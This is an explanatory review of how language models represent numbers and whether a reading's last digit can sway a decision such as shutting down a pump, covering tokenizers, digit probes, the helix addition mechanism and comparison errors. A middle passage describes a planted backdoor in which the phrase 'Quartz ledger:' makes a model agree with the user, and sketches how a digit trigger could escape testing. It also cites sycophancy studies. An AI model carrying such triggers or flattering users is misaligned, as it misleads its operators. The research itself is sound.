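# Numeric surface features as decision cues in language models: when the last digit of an input changes the output

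## What does it mean for a model to decide on a digit and not on a quantity?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one piece at a time. It receives numbers the way it receives words, as strings of characters split into units called tokens, so one number may be one token or several. *Numeracy for Language Models* (2018) observed that the language models of its day treated numerals much like any other word in a fixed vocabulary. Models have improved greatly since, but they still receive the numbers in a prompt as text. People now use these models for decisions that depend on numbers, such as whether to approve a loan or stop a machine. The decision should depend on the quantity, but it could instead depend on how the number looks, for instance on its last digit.

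The evidence on how often this happens is incomplete. No published study appears to have changed only the last digit of a sensor reading and measured what a language model decides about safety. The available results come from related tasks (credit decisions, moral verdicts, comparisons of quantities), and applying them to sensors requires some care.

### Values and surface features

The *value* of a numeral is the quantity it stands for, with its unit. By this definition, 3 km and 3000 m have the same value. Specialists don't all agree. In a report from NIST, the US standards institute, a few physicists and chemists who were asked how many quantity values those two expressions make answered "one", "two" and "it depends".

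A *numeric surface feature* is a property of how a number is written, such as its last digit or whether that digit is odd or even. Other examples are trailing zeros (71.3 or 71.30), the number of decimal places (71 or 71.3), separators (1,250 or 1250, a decimal point or a decimal comma) and script (Western digits, Arabic-Indic digits, or words).

Changing a number's separators or script leaves its value the same, so a model that changes its answer in response has made a mistake. A change to the last digit is harder to interpret because it also changes the value. Editing 71.3 to 71.4, for example, raises the temperature by a tenth of a degree, so blaming the digit for a changed answer requires a separate argument that the tenth of a degree did not matter.

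### A pump with a limit

Suppose a language model monitors a pump. Its prompt contains a line of *sensor text*, a measurement written in words and numerals, such as "bearing temperature 71.3 °C". Its instructions are to answer "continue" below 80.0 °C and "shut down" at 80.0 °C or above. Changing the reading from 79.9 to 80.0 should change the answer, because the temperature reaches the limit. Changing it from 71.3 to 71.4 is also a step of a tenth of a degree, but it should not change the answer, because both readings are below the limit.

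Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, ran similar tests on eight models. In one scenario, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 where the rules require 680, so the correct decision is to deny. Adding a vivid hardship story or an equally long passage about a botanical garden should not change that decision, but raising the score to 700 should produce an approval. The higher score is a control, and the pump test needs one too. A model that answered "continue" to every prompt would look perfectly robust to a switch from 71.3 to 71.4, but it would also give that answer when the bearing was hot enough to melt.

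### Distance in text, distance in value

The *Levenshtein distance*, the usual measure of how far apart two strings are, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions that turns one into the other. The distances for the pump are as follows.

| Change in the reading | Character edits | Change in value | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.3 to 71.4 | 1 | 0.1 °C | No |
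| 71.3 to 91.3 | 1 | 20 °C | Yes |
| 79.9 to 80.0 | 3 | 0.1 °C | Yes |
| 71.3 to 71.30 | 1 | none | No |

Changing one character in a reading can shift the temperature by twenty degrees or not at all, while the smallest step across the limit takes three such changes. A system that judged readings by how similar they look as text would therefore treat some distant temperatures as close and some close ones as far apart.

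Some models judge numbers partly as strings of digits. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) asked six models from 2024 to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. Numerical distance on a logarithmic scale accounted for about 61% of the variation in the ratings, Levenshtein distance between their digits for about 21%, and the two together for about 73%. The paper also tested a practical choice, in which a chemist needs a concentration of 785 ppm and has test tubes at 685 and 791. The right tube is 791, but 685 shares two digits with the target. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, chose the lookalike in 37% of such three-digit cases and 47% of five-digit ones, while GPT-4o did so in 0.02% and 0.41%. This wide gap suggests that reading numbers as text can lead to the error but doesn't have to. None of the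 six was a reasoning model of the sort now common.

Newer evidence comes from embedding models, which convert a phrase into a list of numbers so that phrases with similar meanings land close together. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 of them on lengths, masses, volumes and times. Two widely used models placed 2.5 metres closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, presumably because of the shared ".5". In a test of which of two measurements was closer to a third, the best model got 75% of comparisons right and the average was 68%, against 50% for guessing. Larger models had no clear advantage. Embedding models don't make decisions, so these results show how software can represent a measurement and are only indirect evidence of what a model would do with the pump.

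### Why the last digit is a good place to look

On an ideal instrument, the last digit gives information about the quantity being measured. NI, a maker of measuring equipment, gives the example of a noise-free voltmeter with 200,000 counts on its 10-volt range, where one step in the last digit corresponds to 100 microvolts at the input. Actual sensors are noisy, and noise makes the last digit unreliable before it affects the others.

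Thermometer noise must be several times larger than the display's last decimal place, not just somewhat larger, to make the last digit effectively random. Suppose the bearing stays at a steady temperature and the thermometer's random error is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, in degrees. If the display shows tenths, the last digit cycles once per degree. Once σ is more than a few tenths, the share of readings that end in any particular digit differs from one tenth by at most about 0.2 × exp(−2π²σ²). At σ = 0.5 this is 0.0014, so each digit appears between 9.86% and 10.14% of the time, whatever the true temperature. At σ = 0.1, which is one step of the display, the most common digit can still account for 38% of readings.

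Low-noise instruments are therefore an exception to the pattern of near-uniform last digits. In *Uncertainty Due to Finite Resolution Measurements*, Phillips, Tolman and Estler similarly note that with limited resolution and Gaussian noise, the spread of results depends strongly on where the true value lies. But near-uniform last digits are common enough in practice for investigators to rely on them. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which handles scientific misconduct, compared the rightmost digits of invented and genuine radioactivity counts in one notebook. According to ORI's *Check Rightmost Digits for Uniform Distribution*, only the invented ones departed significantly from uniform.

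A reading of 71.4 suggests a slightly warmer bearing than 71.3, but with σ = 0.5 the reading only moves from 17.4 standard deviations below the pump's limit to 17.2. No sensible shutdown policy could depend on that difference. So when a reading is far from the limit, a model that reacts strongly to the last digit cannot be reacting to the state of the pump.

The last digits of a long log may matter jointly even where a single one does not. *Noise averaging and measurement resolution* (Potzick, 1999) analysed how averaging many noisy measurements reduces the error that comes from rounding to a display's steps. A digit can also give information about the instrument. A thermometer that resolves only half a degree should never print 71.3, so a model would have good reason to treat that reading as suspect.

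### Cues, margins and flips

A *decision cue* is any feature of the input whose change alters the model's decision or its probability. The bearing temperature should be a cue for the pump decision. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) study choices of wording or content that act as cues even though they neither tell the model what to answer nor bear on the question. They put a list of ten animals before a question asking whether the model's favourite number was 5 or 7. Qwen2.5-14B answered 7 with probability 0.993 after one list and 5 with the same probability after another. When the bearing temperature is far from the limit, its last digit would be an irrelevant cue of this kind if it affected the pump decision.

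One can measure how much a cue moves a decision by the change in the *margin*, the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other. If the model gives "continue" a probability of 0.95 and "shut down" 0.05, the margin is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 natural-log units (nats). If changing a digit shifts the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.40, the margin drops to about 0.4, but "continue" is still the more likely answer, so a study that recorded only the more likely answer would miss the effect.

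Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked Qwen3-4B to name a number between 1 and 30. On a held-out prompt, editing the model's internal activations shifted the odds between candidate numbers as it had before, yet every answer they tested remained 17. These experiments used internal edits and concern numbers that a model produces. The same principle applies to numbers it reads, because a shift in the odds changes the model's top answer only if it is large enough to overcome that answer's lead.

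The *flip rate* is the share of test pairs in which the decision changes. Engineers will want this figure because pumps respond to decisions, not log-probabilities. It also shows changes that accuracy misses, since accuracy stays the same when as many answers go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) reports roughly this pattern for logic puzzles, where small symbolic edits left the accuracy of most models nearly unchanged while individual predictions kept flipping.

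Flip rates miss any change that doesn't cross the decision threshold. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to divide a probability between two patients competing for treatment, then added a sentence of social background. They reported both flips past 0.5 and the average shift in probability, and chose their sample size for the shift because measuring flip rates precisely would have taken impractically many runs. It seems wise to record both measures in a *digit-swap test* too, where the same prompt is run again with one digit changed.

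A model can learn an irrelevant cue by accident, when a feature happens to predict the right label in the training data. This is a *shortcut*. Somebody can also plant a cue deliberately. A *backdoor* is a planted rule that makes a model behave differently when a certain feature, the trigger, is present. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example in which a small model learns to name the capital of Peru correctly even when the user suggests Quito. In part of the training data, however, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" precedes the question, and there the target answer agrees with the user, right or wrong. The *attack success rate*, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears, is near 1.00 for a working backdoor, while accuracy on untriggered inputs stays at about 0.88. To find the backdoor by testing, the model's owner would have to guess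 the phrase.

A digit would be an unusual trigger by comparison. If the pump model had learnt to answer "continue" whenever a reading ends in 7, about one noisy reading in ten would trigger that answer. The owner's ordinary tests would include many such readings, but nobody would notice the pattern without sorting the results by last digit.

### Three explanations for a changed answer

If a digit swap changes the model's answer about the pump, the harmless explanation is *threshold dependence*, meaning that the swap moved the reading across the limit. Every flip should then occur between readings on either side of 80.0, and go from "continue" to "shut down" as the temperature rises. If the limit is changed to 90.0, the flips should move there too. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran a similar test on models that judge whether an AI agent's conduct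 was safe. When they replaced a strict written policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts flipped, nearly all from unsafe to safe, as one would want when the policy is relaxed.

The same judges also showed *general instability*, meaning their verdicts flipped under edits that should not matter. Weng and colleagues reran identical prompts to measure how often verdicts changed on their own, then counted flips beyond that baseline. Rewrites that preserved a policy's content raised the flip rate by as much as 9.1 percentage points. If the pump model is merely unstable, changing 71.3 to 71.4 will flip its answer about as often as rewording a sentence or adding a stray space, and in both directions. Flips that go equally both ways cancel out in an average, so Chun and Elkins report the difference in approval rates separately from the flip rate. Their hardship stories hardly changed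 the approval rate. The effect size was 0.003 on Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two proportions, compared with 0.3 to 0.8 in studies of people in comparable settings. An effect that small rules out a steady push in one direction, but individual decisions could still be flipping.

Models change their answers more often on cases where they are already undecided. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) had models sort rules by whether an automated verifier could check them, and reworded the same rules in a neutral template. Claude Opus changed its label on 33% of borderline cases and 5% of clear ones, and GPT-4o on 44% and 7%, though some other models barely moved. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found the same pattern with a much stronger influence, a user who voices the opposite opinion. Across ten frontier models, the effect was about 40 percentage points larger on questions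 where a model's repeated answers varied than on questions it always answered the same way. Clear cases can also flip, and unambiguous items accounted for 18% to 43% of flips in the tests by Weng and colleagues. A single flip at 71.3 °C is therefore weak evidence of an effect specific to digits.

A model that decides on a digit would follow a *digit rule*, in which one digit shifts the output in the same direction wherever it appears. For example, the model would favour "continue" more at readings of 61.7, 66.7 and 71.7 than at neighbouring readings, and would still do so if the limit moved to 90.0. Other small edits would have much less effect. One pair of readings cannot establish such a rule, which requires testing all ten digits at many temperatures, with harmless edits for comparison.

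A rough formula helps to keep the explanations apart. Write the margin for "continue" over "shut down" as

m = f(v − L) + g(d) + e

where v is the temperature, L the limit, d the last digit, and e whatever the wording and chance contribute. Threshold dependence lives in f, instability in e, and a digit rule in g. Adding up separate effects in this way is a simplification, but it has some support. Boix-Adsera and Tessler fitted a sum of individual cue effects to the margins of open models, and it typically explained about three quarters of the variation on prompts outside the fit. A backdoor that fires only on a combination of features would escape it.

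The formula also shows how counting flipped answers can mislead. Suppose g adds one nat towards "continue" for readings that end in 7, and nothing for other digits. At 71.7 °C the margin might go from 8 to 9, which doesn't change the answer. At 80.7 °C it might go from −0.5 to +0.5, and the pump keeps running above its limit. Flip counts would place every failure close to 80 °C, where threshold dependence and ordinary variation would be the likely explanations. The margins at 71.7 °C would show the same one-nat shift, even though the answer there stays the same.

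## How does a model take in a number, and is the last digit available inside it?

A model can follow a rule based on a number's last digit only if information about that digit reaches the part of the computation that produces the answer. The model first splits the text into tokens, then looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes those lists through a few dozen layers. It could in principle lose information about the digit at any of these steps.

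### Splitting 1234.5 into tokens

A *tokenizer* cuts text into tokens before the model runs. Mistral 7B, a small open model, has one token per digit. Llama 3 8B has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) call this the common choice for modern models. Some older vocabularies are less regular. GPT-J has single tokens for the numbers up to 361, and Pythia-6.9B has them for the numbers up to 557 (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*).

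A tokenizer that separates digits splits 1234.5 into 1, 2, 3, 4, the decimal point and 5. One that groups up to three digits can start from either end of the whole-number part. Grouping from the left gives 123, 4, the point and 5, while grouping from the right gives 1, 234, the point and 5. The table shows which token changes when somebody edits the end of a number.

| Edit | One token per digit | Groups of three, from the left | Groups of three, from the right |
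|---|---|---|---|
| 1234.5 to 1234.6 | 5 becomes 6 | 5 becomes 6 | 5 becomes 6 |
| 1234 to 1235 | 4 becomes 5 | 4 becomes 5 | 234 becomes 235 |
| 71.3 to 71.4 | 3 becomes 4 | 3 becomes 4 | 3 becomes 4 |
| 71.35 to 71.36 | 5 becomes 6 | 35 becomes 36 | 35 becomes 36 |
| 71.3 to 71.30 | a 0 is added | 3 becomes 30 | 3 becomes 30 |

If a pump model gets readings with one decimal, such as 71.3, the last digit is its own token under all of these schemes because it stands alone after the point. In whole numbers or numbers with two decimals, a tokenizer that groups digits can merge the last one with its neighbours. The tokens 35 and 36 are then separate vocabulary entries, and nothing in the input shows that they share a 3. Even a trailing zero after the decimal point changes the tokens.

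### From tokens to activations

For each token the model looks up an *embedding*, a list of numbers (often several thousand) that it learnt in training. Each layer then adds two contributions to the list:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the list at one token's position after layer l. These lists are the model's *activations*. a(l) comes from *attention*, which brings in information from other positions, and m(l) comes from an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one position at a time.

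In models of this kind, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In the reading 71.3, the activations at 71 cannot reflect the .3 that follows, so the full reading is first available at the final 3. That 3 has the same token embedding as a 3 in a list of parts, so the layers have to combine it with the preceding tokens before it can represent three tenths of a degree.

The last digit is inside the model in a minimal sense, because its token has a distinct embedding and later positions can retrieve the digit through attention. It is less clear whether later layers keep the digit in a form that the rest of the network can easily read, and whether anything depends on it. Researchers often count a property as easy to read if a weighted sum of the activations recovers it, since the model's own components start by taking weighted sums.

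### Reading digits from circles

Levy and Geva trained *probes*, small models that read a property from a language model's activations. They fed Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the whole numbers up to 2000, one at a time, and recorded the activations at each number's last token. For each digit t, a probe had to map these activations to a point on a circle,

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)),

so that the ten digits sit 36 degrees apart. The angle of the predicted point then gives the digit. The probes learnt from 1,800 numbers, and the test used the other 200, counting a number as correct only if every digit was right.

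The probes' accuracy, averaged over all but the earliest layers, was 0.91 for Llama and 0.92 for Mistral. Levy and Geva report in an appendix that the probes recovered every test number in Mistral's best layer. The results are similar even though the two models have different tokenizers. Llama has a single token for 375, but its activations still contain the 3, the 7 and the 5 as separate readable parts.

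A flexible probe can compute a property that the model itself never uses in that form. To test for this, Levy and Geva trained the same kind of probe on each number's digits in other bases. Accuracy in base 9 was 0.07 for Llama and 0.08 for Mistral. Base 5 had the highest accuracy of these bases, at 0.67 and 0.72, and none of the rest exceeded 0.16. The decimal digits are probably a feature of the activations, because the probes mostly fail at similar tasks of about the same difficulty.

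They also tried to place the whole value on a single circle with 2000 positions, which succeeded less than 1% of the time. Positions on that circle are 0.18 degrees apart, so an error of five degrees would leave a decimal digit readable but move the value by nearly 28 steps.

The digit circles may not require digits in the text. Levy and Geva applied the Llama probes, without further training, to the words from "zero" to "fifty", and accuracy peaked at 68.6%. A model that learnt to react to numbers ending in 7 might therefore also react to "twenty-seven", though Levy and Geva did not test this.

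To find out whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva edited them. On prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they changed the activations to shift one digit by five, for example turning the tens digit from 7 to 2. When they edited the units digit, the output was exactly the intended number 15% of the time and close to it 50% of the time. A random number would match the target 0.1% of the time, so the circles have some causal role. But most edits failed to produce the intended number, even though Levy and Geva made them as strong as they could while the model still answered with a number. They suggest that Llama may hold other copies of the number, or that some information moves on before the layer they edited.

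### Reading magnitude from a line

The value of a number can also be read from a model's activations, though less exactly. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits. Their probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of a number from a weighted sum of activations. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, but fewer than half fell within 1% of the number.

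An estimate accurate to one per cent is good enough to tell a cool bearing from a hot one but not to recover the last digit, because one per cent of 71.3 °C is about 0.7 °C, or seven steps of the display.

Storing a number more precisely would not let a linear probe read its last digit. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove a result that covers a model that stores each whole number only as a point on a line. A linear classifier can cut the line into at most ten intervals, one for each last digit. But the last digits repeat from 0 to 9 along the line, so any long interval contains all of them in nearly equal shares. For the numbers from 0 to 999, this limits the classifier to 10.9% accuracy, against 10% for guessing. The value determines the last digit, but a component that takes a weighted sum could not extract that digit from the line, and it is far more accessible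 when numbers are represented on circles.

Zhu and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows the model using the last digit. They gave Mistral-7B the sum 5678 + 1234, and it correctly answered 6912. They then ran the model with 9999 in place of 5678, copied the activations at one digit's position, and inserted them into the original run. Doing this at the 8 changed the answer to 6913, at the 7 to 6932, and at the 5 to 10912. Each replacement had the same effect as changing only that digit to a 9, even though the activations at later digits also carry the value of the digits before them.

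Zhu and colleagues also found that the value of the first number remained readable in the activations at the words that followed it. Replacing those activations hardly changed the answer, except at the final position, where the model seems to assemble its result. They describe the values at the other positions as "memorized" rather than "used". Similarly, the last digit could be readable in dozens of places in the pump model's activations without affecting the decision, so finding it with a probe would not show that the model uses it.

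Magnitude seems to influence how activations are arranged more than digit count does. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), the logarithm of the value accounts for 55% to 63% of the variation in distances between number representations, while digit count accounts for 8% to 15%. These figures don't show how much the last digit can matter, because 71 and 74 have the same digit count. Also, a property that accounts for little of the variation can still change a decision if a later component gives it a large weight.

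### The helix and the Clock algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the line and the circles in one model of number representations. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and described the activations at the token of a number a as

h(a) = C · B(a), where B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100].

B(a) has nine entries: one that grows linearly with a, and a cosine and a sine for each of four periods T. C is a matrix fitted to the activations. Each cosine-sine pair traces a circle. A line combined with one circle gives a helix, and the version with four circles is called a *generalised helix*.

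On the period-10 circle, adding 1 to a number turns it 36 degrees. Counting up to 71 takes 71 × 36 = 2,556 degrees, which is seven full turns plus 36 degrees. Counting up to 81 takes eight full turns plus 36 degrees, so 81 lands on the same spot as 71. Counting up to 74 takes seven full turns plus 144 degrees, so 74 lands on a different spot.

| Number | Linear term | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
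|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 71 | 180° | 72° | 36° | 255.6° |
| 74 | 74 | 0° | 288° | 144° | 266.4° |
| 81 | 81 | 180° | 72° | 36° | 291.6° |

The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 carry information only about the last digit, and the period-2 circle carries only whether the number is odd or even. 71 and 81 share the same position on each of these circles, so the linear term or the period-100 circle is needed to tell them apart. A component that read only the period-10 circle would treat 71 and 81 as the same number and place 74 well away from both.

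A little trigonometry shows how easily a network could turn this into a digit rule. For a number ending in d, consider the score

s(d) = cos(36°(d − 7)) + cos(72°(d − 7)) + cos(180°(d − 7)).

The score equals 3 when d is 7 and is never above 0.5 for any other digit. Each cosine in it is a weighted sum of the two coordinates on one circle, so the score is a weighted sum of helix coordinates. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the circles lie in mostly separate directions in GPT-J, so a component could read them with little interference. If it responded only to scores above 2, for example, it would respond to 67, 77 and 87 but not to the numbers between them. Its output could serve as the term g(d) in the formula for the pump's margin. This shows that a digit rule would be easy to build from parts these models already have, but not that any model contains one.

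The models use the helix to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method the *Clock algorithm* because adding two numbers corresponds to adding their angles. In 71 + 8, for example, 71 is at 36 degrees on the period-10 circle, and adding 8 is a turn of 8 × 36 = 288 degrees. The result is 324 degrees, the position of the digit 9, and the other parts of the helix place the answer in the seventies.

1. The model represents each of the two numbers as a helix at its own token.
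2. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies both helices to the last position of the prompt.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with some help from attention, convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

The third step is partly conjecture. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs apply identities such as cos(a+b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate that computation.

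To test the helix, they took a prompt with the wrong first number, replaced the activations at that number with the fitted helix for the right one, and measured how much the score for the original answer rose. At the best layer, the helix achieved 86% of the effect of inserting the real activations, compared with 74% for a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions and 37% for a polynomial fit. GPT-J's mistakes are also consistent with this. About 74% of its wrong numerical answers to sums were off by exactly ten, so the last digit was right and the tens digit was wrong.

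The helix explains less outside addition and subtraction. It did worse than the statistical summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, which suggests that the models also represent numbers in other ways. The helix for the sum also fitted Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models. None of the tasks asked a model to choose an action.

### Last-digit features in a commercial model

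Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, also processes the last digit separately. Its activations contain *features*, recurring patterns that respond to a recognisable property of the text. When the model adds 36 and 59, one group of features uses the approximate sizes of the numbers to estimate a sum of roughly 92. Another group uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5, and the two groups together produce 95.

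The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. One is a table of astronomical observations in which each period lasts 38 or 39 minutes. The current period began at minute 6, so the model predicts that it will end at minute 45. Another is a citation in which the journal's volume number and founding date imply a publication year ending in 5. Replacing the feature in the citation example with one for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

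This evidence is closer to sensor text, because the astronomical table is a log of measurements and a last-digit feature is active in the middle of it. But in both texts the model has to write a number whose last digit depends on the earlier ones. A pump model that answers "continue" or "shut down" does not have to write a number, so the last digit of 71.3 would change its output through this feature only if the feature also affected answers that contain no digits.

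### Larger and newer models

Most of the detailed work concerns models with six to thirteen billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), released between 2021 and 2024. Fu and colleagues studied a much wider range, including Llama-4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS and many others, and found strong patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the models' number embeddings. These patterns alone are weak evidence that the last digit can be read from an embedding. An LSTM, an older type of network, had an even stronger period-10 pattern than a Transformer (the type behind most current language models) trained on the same text, yet probes could not read the last digit from the LSTM's embeddings. Its average embedding for numbers ending in 7 differed from its average for numbers ending in 8, but the embeddings within each group varied so much that the groups overlapped.

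The Transformer in this comparison had about 300 million parameters. A linear probe on its embeddings identified the last digit of numbers from 0 to 999 with about 87% accuracy, and whether they were odd or even with 98%. Fu and colleagues report that probes identify both properties almost perfectly in existing language models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, including for numbers that span several tokens. Even when the tokenizer treats 234 and 235 as unrelated single tokens, these models' embeddings encode their last digits, so the information is available to the rest of the network.

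Probes for the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9 stayed near chance in the 300-million-parameter models. So the embeddings represent properties visible in decimal notation better than arithmetical properties in general. They would already contain the information needed for a rule that depends on whether a reading ends in 7, but probably not for one that depends on whether it is divisible by 7.

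When Fu and colleagues replaced the numbers in each training document with numbers from other documents and left the words in place, the accuracy of the last-digit probe fell from 87% to about 36%. The model had learnt much of what distinguishes one last digit from another through the words that usually surround particular numbers. Associations between digits and words therefore shape a model's number representations from the start, though this does not show that a safety decision depends on a digit.

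All of these methods require access to a model's activations, which outside researchers don't have for most leading commercial systems. The closest substitute is evidence from large open models, but Fu and colleagues tested only whether a digit can be read from their activations, not how the models use it.

### Decimals and long numbers

Sensor readings often have decimals, which the digit probes mostly do not cover. Levy and Geva tested whole numbers up to 2000 and expected their result to extend to fractions, but left that to later work. Kantamneni and Tegmark's main results stop at 99, and they found an abrupt change in GPT-J's representations at 100, so applying the same helix to a pressure of 1,234 kPa would be a guess. Zhu and colleagues tested numbers with up to ten digits, but their probes read magnitude, and they replaced single digits in four-digit numbers. The multi-token results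 of Fu and colleagues are the best evidence that the last digit remains readable in longer whole numbers.

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) does include decimals, but it also tests for magnitude. Linear probes on Mistral-7B predicted the logarithms of numbers in decimal and scientific notation with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.998 on a constructed data set, but only 0.51 on numbers from real scientific papers. The paper attributes the near-perfect fit to very specific prompt formats, and its title suggests a further gap between what probes can read and what models answer. Sensor logs have a fixed format, so they may be closer to the constructed set than to scientific prose, but nobody seems to have checked.

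In a reading such as 71.3, the 3 is a separate token, so it is identifiable at its own position even though the number is a decimal. It is unclear how much information about the 3 remains at the end of the prompt, where the model chooses between "continue" and "shut down", and whether that choice depends on it. The replacement method that Zhu and colleagues used on sums could test this almost unchanged. One would run the pump prompt with 71.7, copy the activations at the final 7 into the same position in a run with 71.3, and measure the change in the margin. A shift would show that information from that position affects the decision, but one such pair could not establish a rule based on the last digit.

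## Can models tell reliably which of two quantities is larger?

A model applies an alarm limit by comparing a reading with it. If the model systematically gets this comparison wrong, the pump in effect runs under a different limit from the one in the prompt.

Comparing two numbers digit by digit works if the model aligns the decimal points and reads from the left. The first digit that differs then determines which number is larger. For example, 79.95 is smaller than 80 because 7 is less than 8, even though the two numbers differ by less than 0.1%. Errors arise when a model aligns the wrong digits, or compares the numerals but ignores the units.

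### The 9.11 error

In July 2024, users asked several chatbots whether 9.11 or 9.9 was bigger. GPT-4o, Moonshot's Kimi and ByteDance's Doubao got it wrong, according to TechNode's *Large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024). ChatGPT and Kimi answered correctly once users added "in terms of numerical value".

The wrong answer would be right for software versions, because version 9.11 comes after version 9.9. 16x Eval, a company blog about testing models, suggests that a model without context may guess the wrong meaning. This explanation fits the two chatbots that corrected themselves, but not every case. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct set out to compare 9.11 and 9.8 as decimals and still chose 9.11, giving the reason that 11 is greater than 8. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*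 (2025) includes an example in which an even smaller model trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, avoided the mistake with 8.11 and 8.9 by rewriting 8.9 as 8.90.

Qwen mistakenly treated the digits after the point as a whole number. This wouldn't matter with a limit of 80 and a reading of 79.95, because the parts before the point differ. But suppose the limit is 80.25 and the logging software drops trailing zeros, so that 80.50 appears as 80.5. The model would compare 5 with 25 and answer "continue", even though the reading is a quarter of a degree above the limit. Between 80.25 and 80.99, it would miss exactly the readings whose second decimal is 0, which appear as 80.3, 80.4 and so on up to 80.9, but it would correctly stop the pump at 80.51.

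A faulty comparison can therefore make a model's output depend on the last digit even if the model has learnt no preference for that digit. This dependence would disappear if every reading and limit had the same number of decimal places, because comparing the digits after the point as whole numbers would then give the right order.

The format of the prompt may also matter. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether 9.8 or 9.11 was bigger, 1,000 times in each of three formats. The model was wrong every time when the question had "Q" and "A" labels, 95% of the time in its official chat format, and never in a simple format that ended with "Answer:". The two numbers are the same in every format, so how the tokenizer splits them cannot fully explain the errors.

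Sandoval then looked for the part of the model that causes the error. Copying layer 10's attention output from a run in the simple format into a failing run corrected the answer in all 1,000 trials, and copying in the other direction caused the error. Copying at layers 9 and 11 did not have these effects. Each attention layer in this model has 32 *heads*, which work separately. Sandoval reports that copying any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads in layer 10 was enough to correct the answer, that seven were never enough, and that no set of odd-numbered heads worked. Sandoval concludes that even-numbered heads specialise in comparing numbers.

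This conclusion comes from one model and essentially one pair of numbers, and it needs replication. Sandoval tried five pairs, of which two produced the error, and the intervention repaired one. Head numbers are also arbitrary, since swapping an even-numbered head with its odd-numbered neighbour, weights included, leaves the model's output unchanged. Training therefore has no obvious reason to sort heads into even and odd.

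The reporting also has problems. One table lists a 0% success rate for single heads, but a figure shows 100% for each even-numbered head on its own. Testing every combination of heads 50 times, as the method section describes, would take millions of trials, but the stated total is "more than 3,000". Because the model always picked its most likely next token, repeating an identical prompt 1,000 times adds little to running it once. The broader claim that the text around a comparison can change the model's answer is more plausible, but an appendix labels the question-and-answer prompt as the one that works, so it is somewhat unclear which format failed.

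### Comparing across units

A reading and the limit it is checked against may be in different units. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The questions covered lengths and masses in metric and imperial units. Five of the models were from the Qwen3 family and two from Olmo 3, and they ranged from 4 to 32 billion parameters.

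Write the two quantities as r₁u₁ and r₂u₂, where r is the numeral and u the unit, and let s be the size of the unit. The difference between them on a logarithmic scale (base 10) is

Q = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂).

The first quantity is larger when Q is positive. The first bracket depends only on the numerals and the second only on the units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m they are 1.96 and −2, so Q is −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly larger. A model that calculated both brackets exactly and added them would never make a mistake. Sasaki and colleagues argue that models use rougher cues, such as which numeral is larger and which unit is larger. They call these cues *heuristics* because they help to predict the answer without fully implementing the correct rule.

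The researchers sorted 5,000 comparisons into 18 groups by Q. In all seven models, accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and fell sharply as Q approached zero. The researchers plot error rates by group but give no overall figure, which would depend on how many close pairs the test contained. The models tended to do worse on comparisons between metric and imperial units than on those within one system. Spelling out "centimeter" and asking for the larger quantity instead of the smaller both tended to help, though neither effect was consistent.

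To find out which cues the models used, Sasaki and colleagues fitted weighted sums of candidate cues to each model's margin between the two answers, averaged per token. The table shows the share of variation in this margin that some of the fits explained when Qwen3-4B-Base made new comparisons of metric lengths.

| Information in the fit | All comparisons | Close comparisons (Q between −0.2 and 0.2) |
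|---|---|---|
| True difference, Q | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact size of each bracket | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only the sign of each bracket | 0.817 | 0.763 |

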